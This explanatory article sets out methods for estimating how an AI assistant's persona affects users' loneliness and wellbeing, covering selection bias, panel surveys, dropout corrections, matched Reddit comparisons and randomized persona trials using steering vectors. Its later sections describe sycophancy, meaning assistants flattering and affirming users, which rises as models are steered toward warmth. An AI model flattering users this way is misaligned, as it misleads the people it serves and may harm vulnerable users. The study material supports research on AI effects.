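# How to measure whether an AI assistant's behavior changes its users' wellbeing

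## What is being measured, and why comparing users does not show it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that converse with people in ordinary language. People use them mostly for practical tasks, but some also turn to them for company or comfort. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults representative of the UK population, a third of whom said they had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous twelve months. Developers decide much of how an assistant behaves in those conversations. They use training, written instructions and sometimes a setting that the user picks to give it a persona, which is a stable manner of responding, such as warm, flattering or formal.

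Whether one persona leaves people better off than another is a question about cause and effect. Comparing people who use a warm assistant with people who use a formal one can easily get even the direction of the effect wrong. Lonely or distressed people may prefer a warm assistant and spend more time with it, so its users may be worse off from the first day. Such differences are called selection when they existed before exposure because people chose, or were steered to, different assistants or amounts of use.

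### Potential outcomes

A user might score 58 on a loneliness questionnaire if she spent a month with a warm persona, and 60 if she spent the same month with a formal one. Statisticians call these two scores her potential outcomes. The causal effect of warmth on her score is the difference between them, −2 points. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines this effect as Yt(u) − Yc(u), where u is the person, t the treatment, c the alternative, and Y the outcome.

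On this definition, the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. "The effect of a warm persona" therefore means little until we specify what the warm persona replaces, which could be a formal persona, last month's version of the same assistant, or no assistant. The definition also implies that we can't observe the effect on a single user, because the user lives through the month once, with one persona, and we never see the score they would have had with the other. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

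Giving her the two personas in turn only partly solves this problem. Holland set out the assumptions that such a test needs, which are that the timing of each treatment makes no difference and that the first treatment doesn't affect the response to the second. Both are doubtful for a lonely person, who may find a job or lose a friend between one month and the next, and who may miss the warm persona once the formal one has replaced it. Researchers mostly settle for averages over groups instead.

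### The selection term

*The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, uses hospitals to show how comparing averages can mislead. In a 2005 US health survey, people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Everyone else averaged 2.07. Hospitals do harm some patients, but the more likely explanation is that sick people go to hospital, and would have been sicker than everyone else even if they had stayed at home.

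The same chapter splits the observed difference into two parts. Write Y(warm) and Y(formal) for the score a person would have with each persona, E for an average, and a vertical bar for "among those who". Then:

E[Y(warm) | chose warm] − E[Y(formal) | chose formal]

= E[Y(warm) − Y(formal) | chose warm]

\+ { E[Y(formal) | chose warm] − E[Y(formal) | chose formal] }

The top line is the difference we can compute from the data. The second line is the causal effect among the people who chose the warm persona. The part in braces is the selection term, the gap there would have been between the two groups even if everyone had used the formal persona. The equation always holds because it only subtracts and adds back the same quantity, the score that warm users would have had with the formal persona. Nobody can observe that score, so we cannot tell from the two averages alone how much of the difference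 is selection.

An invented example gives a feel for the sizes. A company has 10,000 users. With the formal persona, 1,000 vulnerable users would have a loneliness score of 60 and the other 9,000 would score 40. The warm persona lowers everyone's score by 2. Half of the vulnerable users choose it and so do a tenth of the others, which makes 1,400 warm users (500 vulnerable, 900 not) and 8,600 formal ones (500 vulnerable, 8,100 not). The averages are:

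- warm users: (500 × 58 + 900 × 38) / 1,400 = 45.1
- formal users: (500 × 60 + 8,100 × 40) / 8,600 = 41.2

The warm group is about 4 points lonelier than the formal group, although the warm persona made every person in it less lonely, by about 2 points on average. With the formal persona, the same 1,400 people would have averaged 47.1, so the selection term is about +6, and −2 + 6 = +4. The selection term comes entirely from who is in each group. Vulnerable people make up 36% of the warm users and 6% of the formal users, a gap of 30 percentage points, and they score 20 points higher than other people, which gives 0.30 × 20 = 6.

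Changing the true effect while keeping everyone's choices the same gives this:

| True effect of the warm persona | Warm users | Formal users | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers loneliness by 2 | 45.1 | 41.2 | +4 |
| No effect | 47.1 | 41.2 | +6 |
| Raises loneliness by 2 | 49.1 | 41.2 | +8 |

An analyst with only the two averages would probably blame the warm persona in all three cases. Its users would look less lonely than the others only if the persona lowered loneliness by more than 6 points.

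Someone who knew which users were vulnerable could solve the problem by comparing users within each group, 58 against 60 among the vulnerable and 38 against 40 among the rest. Real data seldom identify the vulnerable users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and followed some heavy users for months. A small set of those users had increasingly emotional conversations. The researchers wrote that they knew too little about these people to say whether the model's behavior or events in their lives caused the change. In a separate experiment by the same team, participants who reported more loneliness before the study had more emotional conversations during it, which is the kind of sorting that the invented example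 assumes. Loneliness may also lead to heavier use, rather than result from it.

### Whose effect

Suppose now that warmth, instead of helping everyone equally, lowers the loneliness of vulnerable users by 6 points and does nothing for anyone else. The average effect over all 10,000 users is −0.6. Among the people who chose the warm persona it is −2.1, because more than a third of them are vulnerable, and among those who did not choose it the effect would have been −0.3. A company deciding whether to make warmth the default for everyone needs the −0.6, while a company asking what the option did for the people who picked it needs the −2.1. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study tries to estimate the estimand. Defining it means specifying which change is of interest, compared with what, for whom and over what period.

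When effects differ between people, the observed difference is the sum of the population average effect, selection, and one further term. Cunningham, in *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, derives this term as the share of people who did not take the treatment, multiplied by the difference between the effect on takers and the effect on everyone else. In the altered example the term is 0.86 × (−2.14 + 0.35) = −1.54. The observed difference is then −0.60 + 5.98 − 1.54 = +3.84, so the warm users still look lonelier.

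Cunningham gives the example of a doctor with perfect foresight who puts a patient on a ventilator only if the patient will live longer that way. Across his ten imaginary patients, a ventilator adds 0.6 years of life on average, yet the ventilated patients live an average of 0.4 years less than the others. The doctor's skill at choosing treatments makes the comparison misleading. A company that steered distressed users toward the persona most likely to help them would bias its own data in the same way.

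### Behavior, use and loss

People debating AI and wellbeing often confuse three effects. The behavior effect is the change in wellbeing caused by an assistant acting one way instead of another, for people who use it either way. The use effect is the change caused by using an assistant more, less or not at all. The loss effect is the change caused by losing an assistant, or a way of relating to it, that a user already had.

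Another invented user shows how much these effects can differ. Her loneliness score would be 40 with a formal assistant, 38 with a warm one and 41 with none. If the company withdraws the warm assistant after she has had it for a year, she scores 45 the month after, where she would have scored 38 had she kept it. For her, the behavior effect of warmth is −2, the use effect of the warm assistant is −3, and the loss effect is +7. Reversing the behavior effect would have predicted a rise of only 2. The signs need not correspond either, since a persona might do nothing for people's wellbeing while they have it and still hurt them when it is withdrawn.

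A developer choosing how to train a model needs to know the behavior effect. The use effect is relevant to whether to advise people to use assistants less, or to build in reminders and limits. Once people have grown attached to a model, the loss effect matters for deciding how to retire it, such as how much notice to give and what replacement to offer. An estimate of one effect is weak evidence for decisions that depend on another. Distress after a model's retirement does not prove that the model was good for its users, and an experiment in which people give up their assistants for a month cannot show which persona to train.

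The use effect also depends on what people would otherwise do with the time. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the published plan for an experiment in France, suggests that daily personal conversations with an AI might strengthen friendships by helping people cope, or might take the place of seeing friends. They might also relieve worries or encourage brooding. The experiment will estimate the effect, after about 28 days, of assigning adults from an online panel to one such conversation a day, compared with carrying on as usual. Participants choose their own assistant, so the result will be a use effect, averaged over the personas of the assistants they choose.

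### Measuring wellbeing

Most of the outcome measures are short questionnaires that psychologists and health services used long before chatbots. The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 statements, such as "I have nobody to talk to", which people rate from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80, the range used for the invented scores above. There is no agreed cut-off, though *Prevalence and predictors of loneliness among university students* treats 60 or more as indicating greater loneliness. Studies of AI mostly use the eight-item or three-item version, which loses some precision. *Psychometric Evaluation of Three Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale* reports a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to the different items correlate and has a maximum of 1, of 0.89 to 0.94 for the full scale and 0.72 to 0.87 for the three-item version.

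The usual measure of general wellbeing is the WHO-5, a questionnaire published by the World Health Organization (WHO, 2024). Respondents report how often in the last two weeks they felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their days held things that interested them. The total, multiplied by four, gives a score from 0 to 100. A score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing and is a reason to check further. Symptoms of depression and anxiety are measured separately, with questions from the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and the Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD). The PHQ-4 combines two questions from each. Under the scoring rules in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), guidance for official surveys, each answer counts from 0 to 3, and a total of 3 or more on either pair marks a person as at risk. These are screening tools and cannot provide a diagnosis.

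Emotional dependence scales are newer to this field and measure a person's relation to the assistant. Phang and colleagues adapted one from research on dependence between people and scored it from 1 to 5. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, quotes an item from another: "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". A high score suggests a large loss effect later, but it does not show that the person is worse off now. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) introduced a scale of emotional bonding with AI that includes separation anxiety, and people who scored higher on it tended to report more flourishing in connection with AI (a correlation of 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match). Everyone answered at a single point in time, so selection could explain this correlation too.

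Dependence scales also lack a natural starting value, because someone who has never used an assistant cannot depend on it. Phang and colleagues first measured dependence at the end of week one of their experiment, so their baseline already included any effect of that week.

#### Standard deviations

To compare scales with different ranges, researchers convert results into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores are spread around their average. In *The Effect of Loneliness on Social Networking Sites Use*, students' scores in Shiraz, Iran, on the 20-item loneliness scale had a mean of 40.4 and a standard deviation of 10.8, so a 2-point fall would be a little under 0.2 SD. Fréget and colleagues call 0.10 SD a common benchmark in survey experiments, and plan for 8,000 people to complete their study to detect effects of about 0.06 SD.

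These are small amounts for an individual. On the three-item scale, which runs from 3 to 9, a Spanish sample in *Meaning in Life* had a standard deviation of 1.20. A fall of 0.1 SD in that sample would be 0.12 points, about how much the average would fall if one person in eight changed a single answer from "some of the time" to "hardly ever".

An effect's size in standard deviations also depends on how much the people measured differ from one another. In the invented population, where most users are alike, the standard deviation is 6, so the same 2 points equal 0.33 SD. An average in these units can also hide an effect concentrated in a few users. In the version where warmth helped only vulnerable users, the average effect was 0.6 points, or 0.1 SD, but the effect was 6 points for one user in ten and none for the rest.

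#### Mood after a chat and wellbeing over a month

Some studies record how people feel right after a conversation, which is quick and gives many readings per person, but is a poor substitute for slower measures. The OECD guidance separates questions about yesterday's feelings from mental health scales because bad moods are normal and suggest a health risk only when they persist for weeks. A lift in mood may also be too brief to matter much. Three extra points for one waking hour in sixteen add less than 0.2 to the day's average, and if the chat replaced a call to a friend, the harm from missing that call falls outside the measured hour. The change in mood from before a chat to after it is also not a causal effect, because people may open a chat when they feel low, and many low moods pass anyway.

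Kirk and colleagues measured both mood after conversations and emotional health after a month in one experiment. A model built to seek a relationship with the user left people in a better mood than one built to avoid it, by about 2.5 percentage points. After a month of near-daily conversations, the two groups' emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, differed by 0.00 SD, with a margin of 0.05 either way. A researcher who measured only mood would have recommended the relationship-seeking model for its effect on wellbeing.

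Researchers using scales that cover a longer period have to wait after a model changes before measuring its effect. The WHO-5 covers the previous two weeks, so someone who fills it in three days after the change is mostly describing the time before it.

### Random assignment and natural experiments

Random assignment deals with selection by taking the choice away from the user. If a computer randomly gives 5,000 of the invented users the warm persona and 5,000 the formal one, each group will contain about 500 vulnerable people. The averages are then 40 and 42, and the difference is the true effect, −2. Researchers don't need to know who is vulnerable, or even that vulnerability matters, because chance approximately balances the groups on everything, including how much each person stands to gain. A typical imbalance in the number of vulnerable people shifts the result by about 0.1 points with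 10,000 users, but by about 1.2 points with 100, which is more than half the size of the effect. People may also ignore their assignment. Researchers handle this by comparing the groups as assigned, which gives the intention-to-treat effect. Estimating the effect on those who followed their assignment takes further assumptions. Dropping out, or attrition, is harder to correct for because the people who leave may be the ones whom the assistant suited least.

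As Cunningham points out, the comparison works without a coin toss whenever the reason for someone's treatment is unrelated to that person's potential outcomes. His second imaginary doctor puts the first 50,000 patients on ventilators and sends the next 50,000 home, regardless of who would benefit, and the difference between the groups is 0.56 years, against a true average effect of 0.59. A natural experiment is a real change made for reasons unrelated to the outcomes of the users it reaches, so it can stand in for random assignment. A company that switches its users to a new model on a date set by its engineering schedule may create one. If it switches them back because people were complaining of distress, the reason for the change is related to the outcome, and the comparison is suspect. Even when the timing is unrelated to wellbeing, existing users get a new behavior and lose an old one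 on the same day, so their wellbeing afterwards reflects both a behavior effect and a loss effect. People who join after the switch experience only the behavior effect.

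## Studies that follow users without assigning anything

Many researchers can neither assign an assistant's behavior nor wait for a company to change it. Instead, they ask people how much they use a chatbot and how they feel, sometimes repeatedly, and adjust for the differences between participants that they can measure. At best, this estimates the effect of using a chatbot rather than the effect of its behavior, because participants choose their own assistants and the researchers rarely know how those assistants behaved.

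One test of such a study is whether it can distinguish users whom a chatbot made lonely from users who became lonely for other reasons. For example, a participant whose partner dies or leaves might talk to a chatbot more because her evenings are empty, and be lonelier because of the loss. Her data could look the same as those of someone whom a chatbot made lonely. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need the date of the loss, measurements of chatbot use and loneliness from before and after it, and a comparison with people who had a similar loss but did not turn to a chatbot.

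### A single survey

Researchers using a one-time survey can adjust only for differences that its questions cover, such as age or income. The survey also cannot show whether loneliness or use of the assistant came first, so it cannot rule out reverse causation, in which loneliness leads people to use the assistant more.

Single surveys also disagree. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among lonely people. Selection could explain both correlations.

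Researchers inside a company can at least measure use from records instead of relying on people's memory. In mid-November 2024, Phang and colleagues showed ChatGPT users an 11-question pop-up survey and linked the 4,076 responses to the users' accounts. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of ChatGPT. The other 2,333 came from a random sample of that mode's users. The two groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to report distress when its voice or personality changed. For about 400 respondents, the team also compared survey answers with the labels its classifiers had given their conversations. People who considered ChatGPT a friend showed emotional cues in a larger share of their conversations.

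A recent bereavement could explain that link, since a grieving person may both confide in ChatGPT and come to see it as a friend. The survey covered people's views of ChatGPT and was run only once, so it can't show whether their wellbeing changed. A second survey linked to the same accounts, with a question about recent losses and their dates, would have allowed a first check of whether bereavement explains the link.

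The same team did get unusually direct evidence about selection. In a sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers found emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. The team's experiment, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional cues. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. But the experiment also recruited its participants elsewhere and gave many of them set tasks, so comparing the two results doesn't measure selection exactly.

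### Asking the same people again

With two or more surveys of the same people, researchers can ask whether loneliness now predicts use later, and whether use now predicts loneliness later. The usual tool is a cross-lagged panel model. Write L for loneliness and U for use, with 1 and 2 for the first and second survey:

L2 = a × L1 + b × U1 + other influences

U2 = c × U1 + d × L1 + other influences

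The numbers a and c describe how stable people's loneliness and chatbot use are between surveys. Among people who were equally lonely at the first survey, b is the difference in later loneliness for each extra unit of earlier use. Similarly, d is the difference in later use for each extra unit of earlier loneliness, among people who started with equal use. If the only link between the two is that lonely people use chatbots more, d will be positive and b should be zero.

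The coefficient b can be positive even when use has no effect. Suppose 400 people score 44 on the 20-to-80 loneliness scale at the first survey. A hundred of them have just lost a partner and use a chatbot for five hours a week, and the other 300 use it for one. Four months later the bereaved score 50, because visits and phone calls have become less frequent, and the others still score 44. The heavier users are now 6 points lonelier than people who started out equally lonely, so b is 1.5 points per weekly hour, even though the chatbot had no effect.

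Noisy questions cause a second problem. Suppose nobody's loneliness ever changes, lonelier people use chatbots more (a correlation of 0.3), and use has no effect. If 40% of the variation in answers to a loneliness question is passing noise, holding the first answer constant removes only part of the difference between lonely people and others, and b will be about 0.10 SD. With a better scale, where noise is 10% of the variation, the false effect shrinks to 0.03.

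*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), the best-known study of this kind, surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used a chatbot socially in the past four months, for example for company or for advice on life decisions. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, and people who used chatbots more tended to report more isolation in the next.

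The second result depends on the measure. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that chatbots change passing feelings of isolation more easily than a person's settled view of their social life. That is plausible, but a single question is also noisier, and in a model that compares people with one another, noise alone can produce this pattern. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

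Their study tests the rival explanation better than most do, because they asked about major life events. Hedrih reports that a breakup tended to be followed by lower social connection four months later but not by more chatbot use. If breakups don't raise use, they can't explain the link between use and loneliness. But the test could miss a short-term effect. If a breakup in January raised use in February, the same survey would record both, and a test of use four months later might not detect the increase. Hedrih lists relocation, a breakup, a new steady relationship and becoming a parent, but doesn't mention a death. Asking for the month of each event and adding bereavement to the list would fix most of these problems.

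A shorter study found the opposite association. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) followed 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges with three surveys about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third, after adjustment for earlier loneliness, social anxiety and depressive symptoms. They also had more social anxiety later, which predicted more loneliness. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Folk and Dunn measured how often people used chatbots and Hu measured how supported they felt. A student who finds a chatbot supportive may also find roommates supportive, and the link with lower loneliness held only among students who had reported strong support from other people at the start.

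### Comparing people with themselves

Fixed effects for each person are a stricter way to use repeated surveys. The model gives everyone their own baseline:

loneliness this month = the person's usual level + the month's general level + β × use this month + other influences

To estimate β, the analyst subtracts each person's average from their monthly figures, then checks whether people are lonelier than usual in months when they use the chatbot more than usual. The subtraction removes anything constant about a person, including temperament, childhood and chronic loneliness, even if nobody measured it. It also removes the false 0.10 from the noisy question, which came from permanent differences between people.

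The effect of a bereavement does not drop out, because the loss changes the person's life partway through the study. Suppose a woman usually scores 40 for loneliness and uses a chatbot for an hour a week. After her partner dies, she scores 52 and uses it for five hours. The model divides the 12-point rise by the four extra hours and estimates that each weekly hour adds 3 points of loneliness. It also can't rule out reverse causation, since loneliness may cause heavy use in the same month. With dated life events, an analyst could add the loss to the model and test whether the woman was lonelier in months of heavier use after the death than in months of lighter use.

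Person-by-person analysis also needs wellbeing measured at least twice, which platform data rarely include. Phang and colleagues fitted a separate trend line to how emotional each person's daily conversations with ChatGPT were. Most of the lines were flat or falling, but a few heavy users' conversations grew more emotional. The lines don't show whether those users' wellbeing changed, because a person might confide more in ChatGPT while feeling better or worse.

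### A year later, with most participants gone

Many participants drop out of studies with long follow-ups. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. Only 439 (37.1%) took the follow-up survey, an average of 12 months later. The team measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support. They also measured three aspects of engagement: intensity of use, use for companionship, and willingness to disclose personal matters.

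Heavier engagement at the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, once the model accounted for wellbeing at the first survey and engagement at the second. The coefficients were −0.03 or −0.04 SD and statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who were more engaged at first tended to be more engaged a year later, and those more engaged a year later had lower wellbeing at that time. The negative result was the product of these two associations, an indirect association of −0.02 to −0.03 SD.

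The second link in that chain is an association between two answers from the same questionnaire, so low wellbeing could have caused the use. Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by simulating use at a point between the surveys, as a weighted average of the two measured values plus noise. The association stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier survey. An average of two surveys contains no information about what happened between them, so the simulation cannot establish the direction of causation.

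Zhang and colleagues also propose that companions affect wellbeing by displacing human contact. More engaged users spent less time with other people in person (−0.14 to −0.17 SD), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But losing a partner would also lead to less time with someone in person, more time with a chatbot and lower wellbeing. The team measured in-person time only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether it fell before or after chatbot use rose. They adjusted for relationship status at the start, but this doesn't account for a partner lost afterwards, and the measures they list include no question about life events. Asking about relationship status, bereavement and in-person time at both surveys, with dates, would have revealed the simplest version of this problem. Shorter gaps between surveys would help establish the order of the changes.

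The baseline survey also came late, since participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month, and half had used it for more than a year. The sample therefore excludes people who tried it and left early, and adjusting for wellbeing at the first survey removes from the estimate any effect the service had already had on those who stayed.

#### The Heckman correction

About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the paid-survey site where the team had found them, which explains most of the dropout. Nearly everyone who was still active took part again. But the odds of returning were 37% lower for each additional standard deviation of use intensity and 27% lower for each additional standard deviation of wellbeing, so the returners were not a random sample. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 at the first survey to 4.41 at the second, and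 some of that drop may reflect who came back.

To adjust for this, Zhang and colleagues used a correction named after the economist James Heckman. In the wellbeing models it works in two steps. First, they predicted each person's chance of returning from their answers at the first survey and from the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific. The prediction is a score z, and the chance of returning is Φ(z), the share of a normal bell curve that lies below z. Second, they computed a quantity called the inverse Mills ratio for each person who returned, and added it to the wellbeing model as an extra variable:

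λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. For someone with an 84% chance of returning, λ is 0.29, and for someone with a 16% chance, it is 1.53. A person who returned despite a 16% chance probably had some strong reason that the survey didn't capture, such as a lot of empty time, and λ is the average strength of those unmeasured reasons. If they go along with low wellbeing, λ will account for that relationship and keep it from distorting the estimates for the other variables.

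This works only if the prediction of who returns includes the right variables in the right form. The unmeasured reasons for returning must also follow a bell curve and be linearly related to the unmeasured influences on wellbeing. No one can check this for the people who left, because their later wellbeing is missing.

In practice, the correction also needs a variable that affects whether people return but has no separate connection to their later wellbeing. Without one, λ nearly duplicates the variables already in the model, and the result depends on the exact shape of the formula. The number of completed Prolific tasks might serve, since Zhang and colleagues used it to predict returning and left it out of the wellbeing model. It was the strongest predictor, with the odds of returning doubling for each SD. But it is doubtful that this number is unrelated to later wellbeing. People who do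 a lot of paid survey work may be short of money, out of a job or often at home alone, and the first wellbeing score will not capture all the later effects of those circumstances.

Even a perfect correction for dropout would not remove the confounding in the case of the bereaved participant. She returned for follow-up, and her bereavement could explain both her heavier chatbot use and her greater loneliness.

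### Matching Reddit users

Researchers can also compare people who used a companion with people who did not but otherwise resemble them. Section one's comparison of vulnerable users with vulnerable users was a simple case of this method, called matching. Exact matches are hard to find across hundreds of characteristics, so researchers often match on a propensity score, which is each person's estimated probability of being a user given everything measured about them beforehand. Among people with equal scores, the measured characteristics should be about equally distributed between users and nonusers, but unmeasured ones may not be.

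Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied this to Reddit's public discussion forums. They found 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" in a forum about Replika, a companion app. They collected these people's Reddit posts from the year before and the year after their first post or comment in any Replika forum. They built three comparison groups: people active in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people active in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and general Reddit users, to whom they assigned made-up start dates.

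The team estimated each person's score from their earlier posting habits, their 500 most common words, and signs of depression, anxiety, stress, loneliness and grief in their writing. It sorted the scores into 100 bands, discarded bands with too few people from either group, and compared Replika users with others inside each band. That left 1,984 Replika users in 70 bands. The team gave more weight to bands with more Replika users, so the result estimates the effect on people who took up Replika and had a counterpart in the comparison group. The largest difference between the groups on any measured characteristic fell from 0.42 SD to 0.23 SD. That is acceptable balance by the usual rule of thumb, but it is larger than many of the effects that researchers in this field hope to detect.

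Yuan and colleagues then used difference-in-differences, subtracting the comparison group's change over time from the Replika group's change. This removes differences between the groups that stay constant. The outcomes were the shares of posts that automated classifiers flagged for various kinds of distress:

| Language flagged for | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with general Reddit users |
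|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58% | +0.58% | +0.44% |
| Depression | +1.28% | +1.83% | +1.67% |
| Suicidal ideation | +1.39% | +0.95% | +0.61% |

All nine estimates are statistically significant, but the gap in loneliness seems to have opened mostly because the comparison groups' posts became less lonely. Their change scores were −0.30 to −0.47, while the Replika group's was 0.03, close to no change. Matching can cause this kind of gap. If Replika users wrote about loneliness more than most people do, the matching would have selected comparison users during an unusually lonely year, and their writing would tend to return to normal afterwards whatever the Replika users did.

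#### What a first post marks

This study uses the date of a person's first post as the start date, but people may have used Replika for months before writing about it, and something prompted them to post when they did. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase one post from a person who had been losing friends, lived on a fixed income, felt driven "a bit crazy" by loneliness and wanted to know whether Replika could help. For someone like that, the start date comes before they began using Replika, and the loneliness was already there. Other people may have been upset when they first posted because Replika had removed its erotic role-play feature, in which case part of their distress would be an effect of losing the feature.

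Posting in a companion forum may also change the outcome measure without changing how anyone feels. The classifiers score a person's whole Reddit history, so a post about how Replika eases loneliness could count as lonely language. The team also identified users by phrases like "my Replika", so the sample overrepresents people attached enough to write that way.

Bereavement is a plausible alternative explanation for these data. The measures of grief-related language rose among Replika users relative to the chatbot and voice-assistant groups, though not relative to general Reddit users. Yuan and colleagues suggest that companions help people express and process grief, but it is at least as likely that some people came to Replika because they were grieving. One of the 18 companion users they interviewed had lost his partner and set up a Character.AI celebrity to resemble her. Yuan and colleagues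 acknowledge that they cannot rule out such life events. They checked by eye that the groups had followed similar trends over the previous year, but the effect of a death two weeks before the first post would barely show in a smoothed line of that length.

Their data could support a stronger test because they already include each person's posts from the year before. Some of those posts will mention a death or a breakup, or appear in forums for widowed or newly single people. Researchers could date those events, plot distress week by week up to the first Replika post, and compare bereaved people who took up Replika with people bereaved equally recently who did not. If distress had been rising for weeks before the first post, Replika could not have started the rise unless the person was already using it when the rise began. The test would still miss anyone who never mentioned the loss on Reddit.

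## Experiments that randomly assign how the assistant behaves

Researchers can avoid the problem of unrecorded bereavements by assigning personas at random. If everyone also uses the assistant on the same schedule, the difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the effect of the assistant's behavior. Participants usually use the assistant for the first time in the experiment, so they don't lose a persona they were already attached to when it starts, and the estimate excludes the effect of such a loss.

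### Assigning a persona

The easiest method is to give the assistant a written instruction, called a system prompt, which the developer places before the conversation and the user doesn't see. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used this method to study sycophancy, which they define as active affirmation of a user's views and reasoning. All their assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One system prompt was enough to produce the sycophantic version. The neutral version took more work because language models tend to agree with users by default. The team had the model write a reply with no instruction about taking sides, then used a second pass to remove validating language. For a challenging version, they added a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws in the user's reasoning.

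Users can undo a written instruction about how the assistant should behave. A lonely participant with a formal assistant might ask it to talk like a close friend. If assistants comply with such requests, the groups end up with similar assistants and the estimated effect shrinks. When Kirk and colleagues simulated requests of this kind, models with written personas moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking.

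A developer can instead train a separate model for each persona. This should make the persona harder for users to override in conversation, but the extra training can alter other behavior. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Kirk and colleagues chose to change the model's internal activations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer while the model runs:

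steered activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. In this trial, a positive dose made the model more relationship-seeking, meaning that it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, disclosed things about itself and showed interest in the user. A negative dose made it cold and formal, and a dose of 0 left it unchanged.

To find v, the team used 15,896 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. For any candidate vector, they could calculate how much it shifted the model's preference between the two:

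shift = log(P(seeking) with v / P(seeking) without v) − log(P(avoiding) with v / P(avoiding) without v)

P is the probability that the model produces that reply. A vector that doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves that of the avoiding reply has a shift of log 4, or about 1.4. Training adjusted v so that adding it gave a large positive shift and subtracting it gave a large negative one. The team trained 32 vectors on two sizes of Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, and picked one for layer 31 of the larger version.

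Steering also gave finer control than instructions. Each unit of λ raised the relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points, while an equivalent step in written instructions raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its style, its score moved by less than 0.25 points. That test used doses of ±1.5, stronger than any in the main trial, so trial participants may have had a little more success in changing the model's style.

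### Checking what else changed

Before the main trial, Kirk and colleagues ran a calibration study with 297 people to check that the vector changed the intended trait without affecting other qualities. Each participant rated three ready-made conversations at different doses, then held a live conversation at a random dose. Six rating scales covered the intended trait, such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Three more covered clarity and grammar, because if a high dose made the model incoherent, people in the main trial might react to that instead of the trait. Ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with the dose while coherence barely changed, and the team chose doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

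People can rate only the qualities they are asked about, so the team also ran 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and safety. At doses between −1 and 1, most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. Sycophancy varied more, rising from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Participants thought that relationship-seeking models remembered more about them, even when the models had no memory of earlier conversations.

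The trial therefore measures the combined effect of warmth and flattery. That is enough for a company choosing between two finished personas, since its users would get both. A company that wants to keep the warmth and remove the flattery needs a different experiment, with four versions of the assistant: warm and flattering, only warm, only flattering, and neither. Comparing the two warm versions would show the effect of adding flattery to a warm assistant. None of the main trials described here has this design.

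### Five doses over four weeks

The main trial ran in spring 2025. Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation with the model, about 400 at each dose. They talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, for a fixed hourly wage. Kirk and colleagues randomized two other features separately. Half the participants chose from a list of emotional and personal topics, and the other half debated UK policy. Half of all participants also had a model that remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

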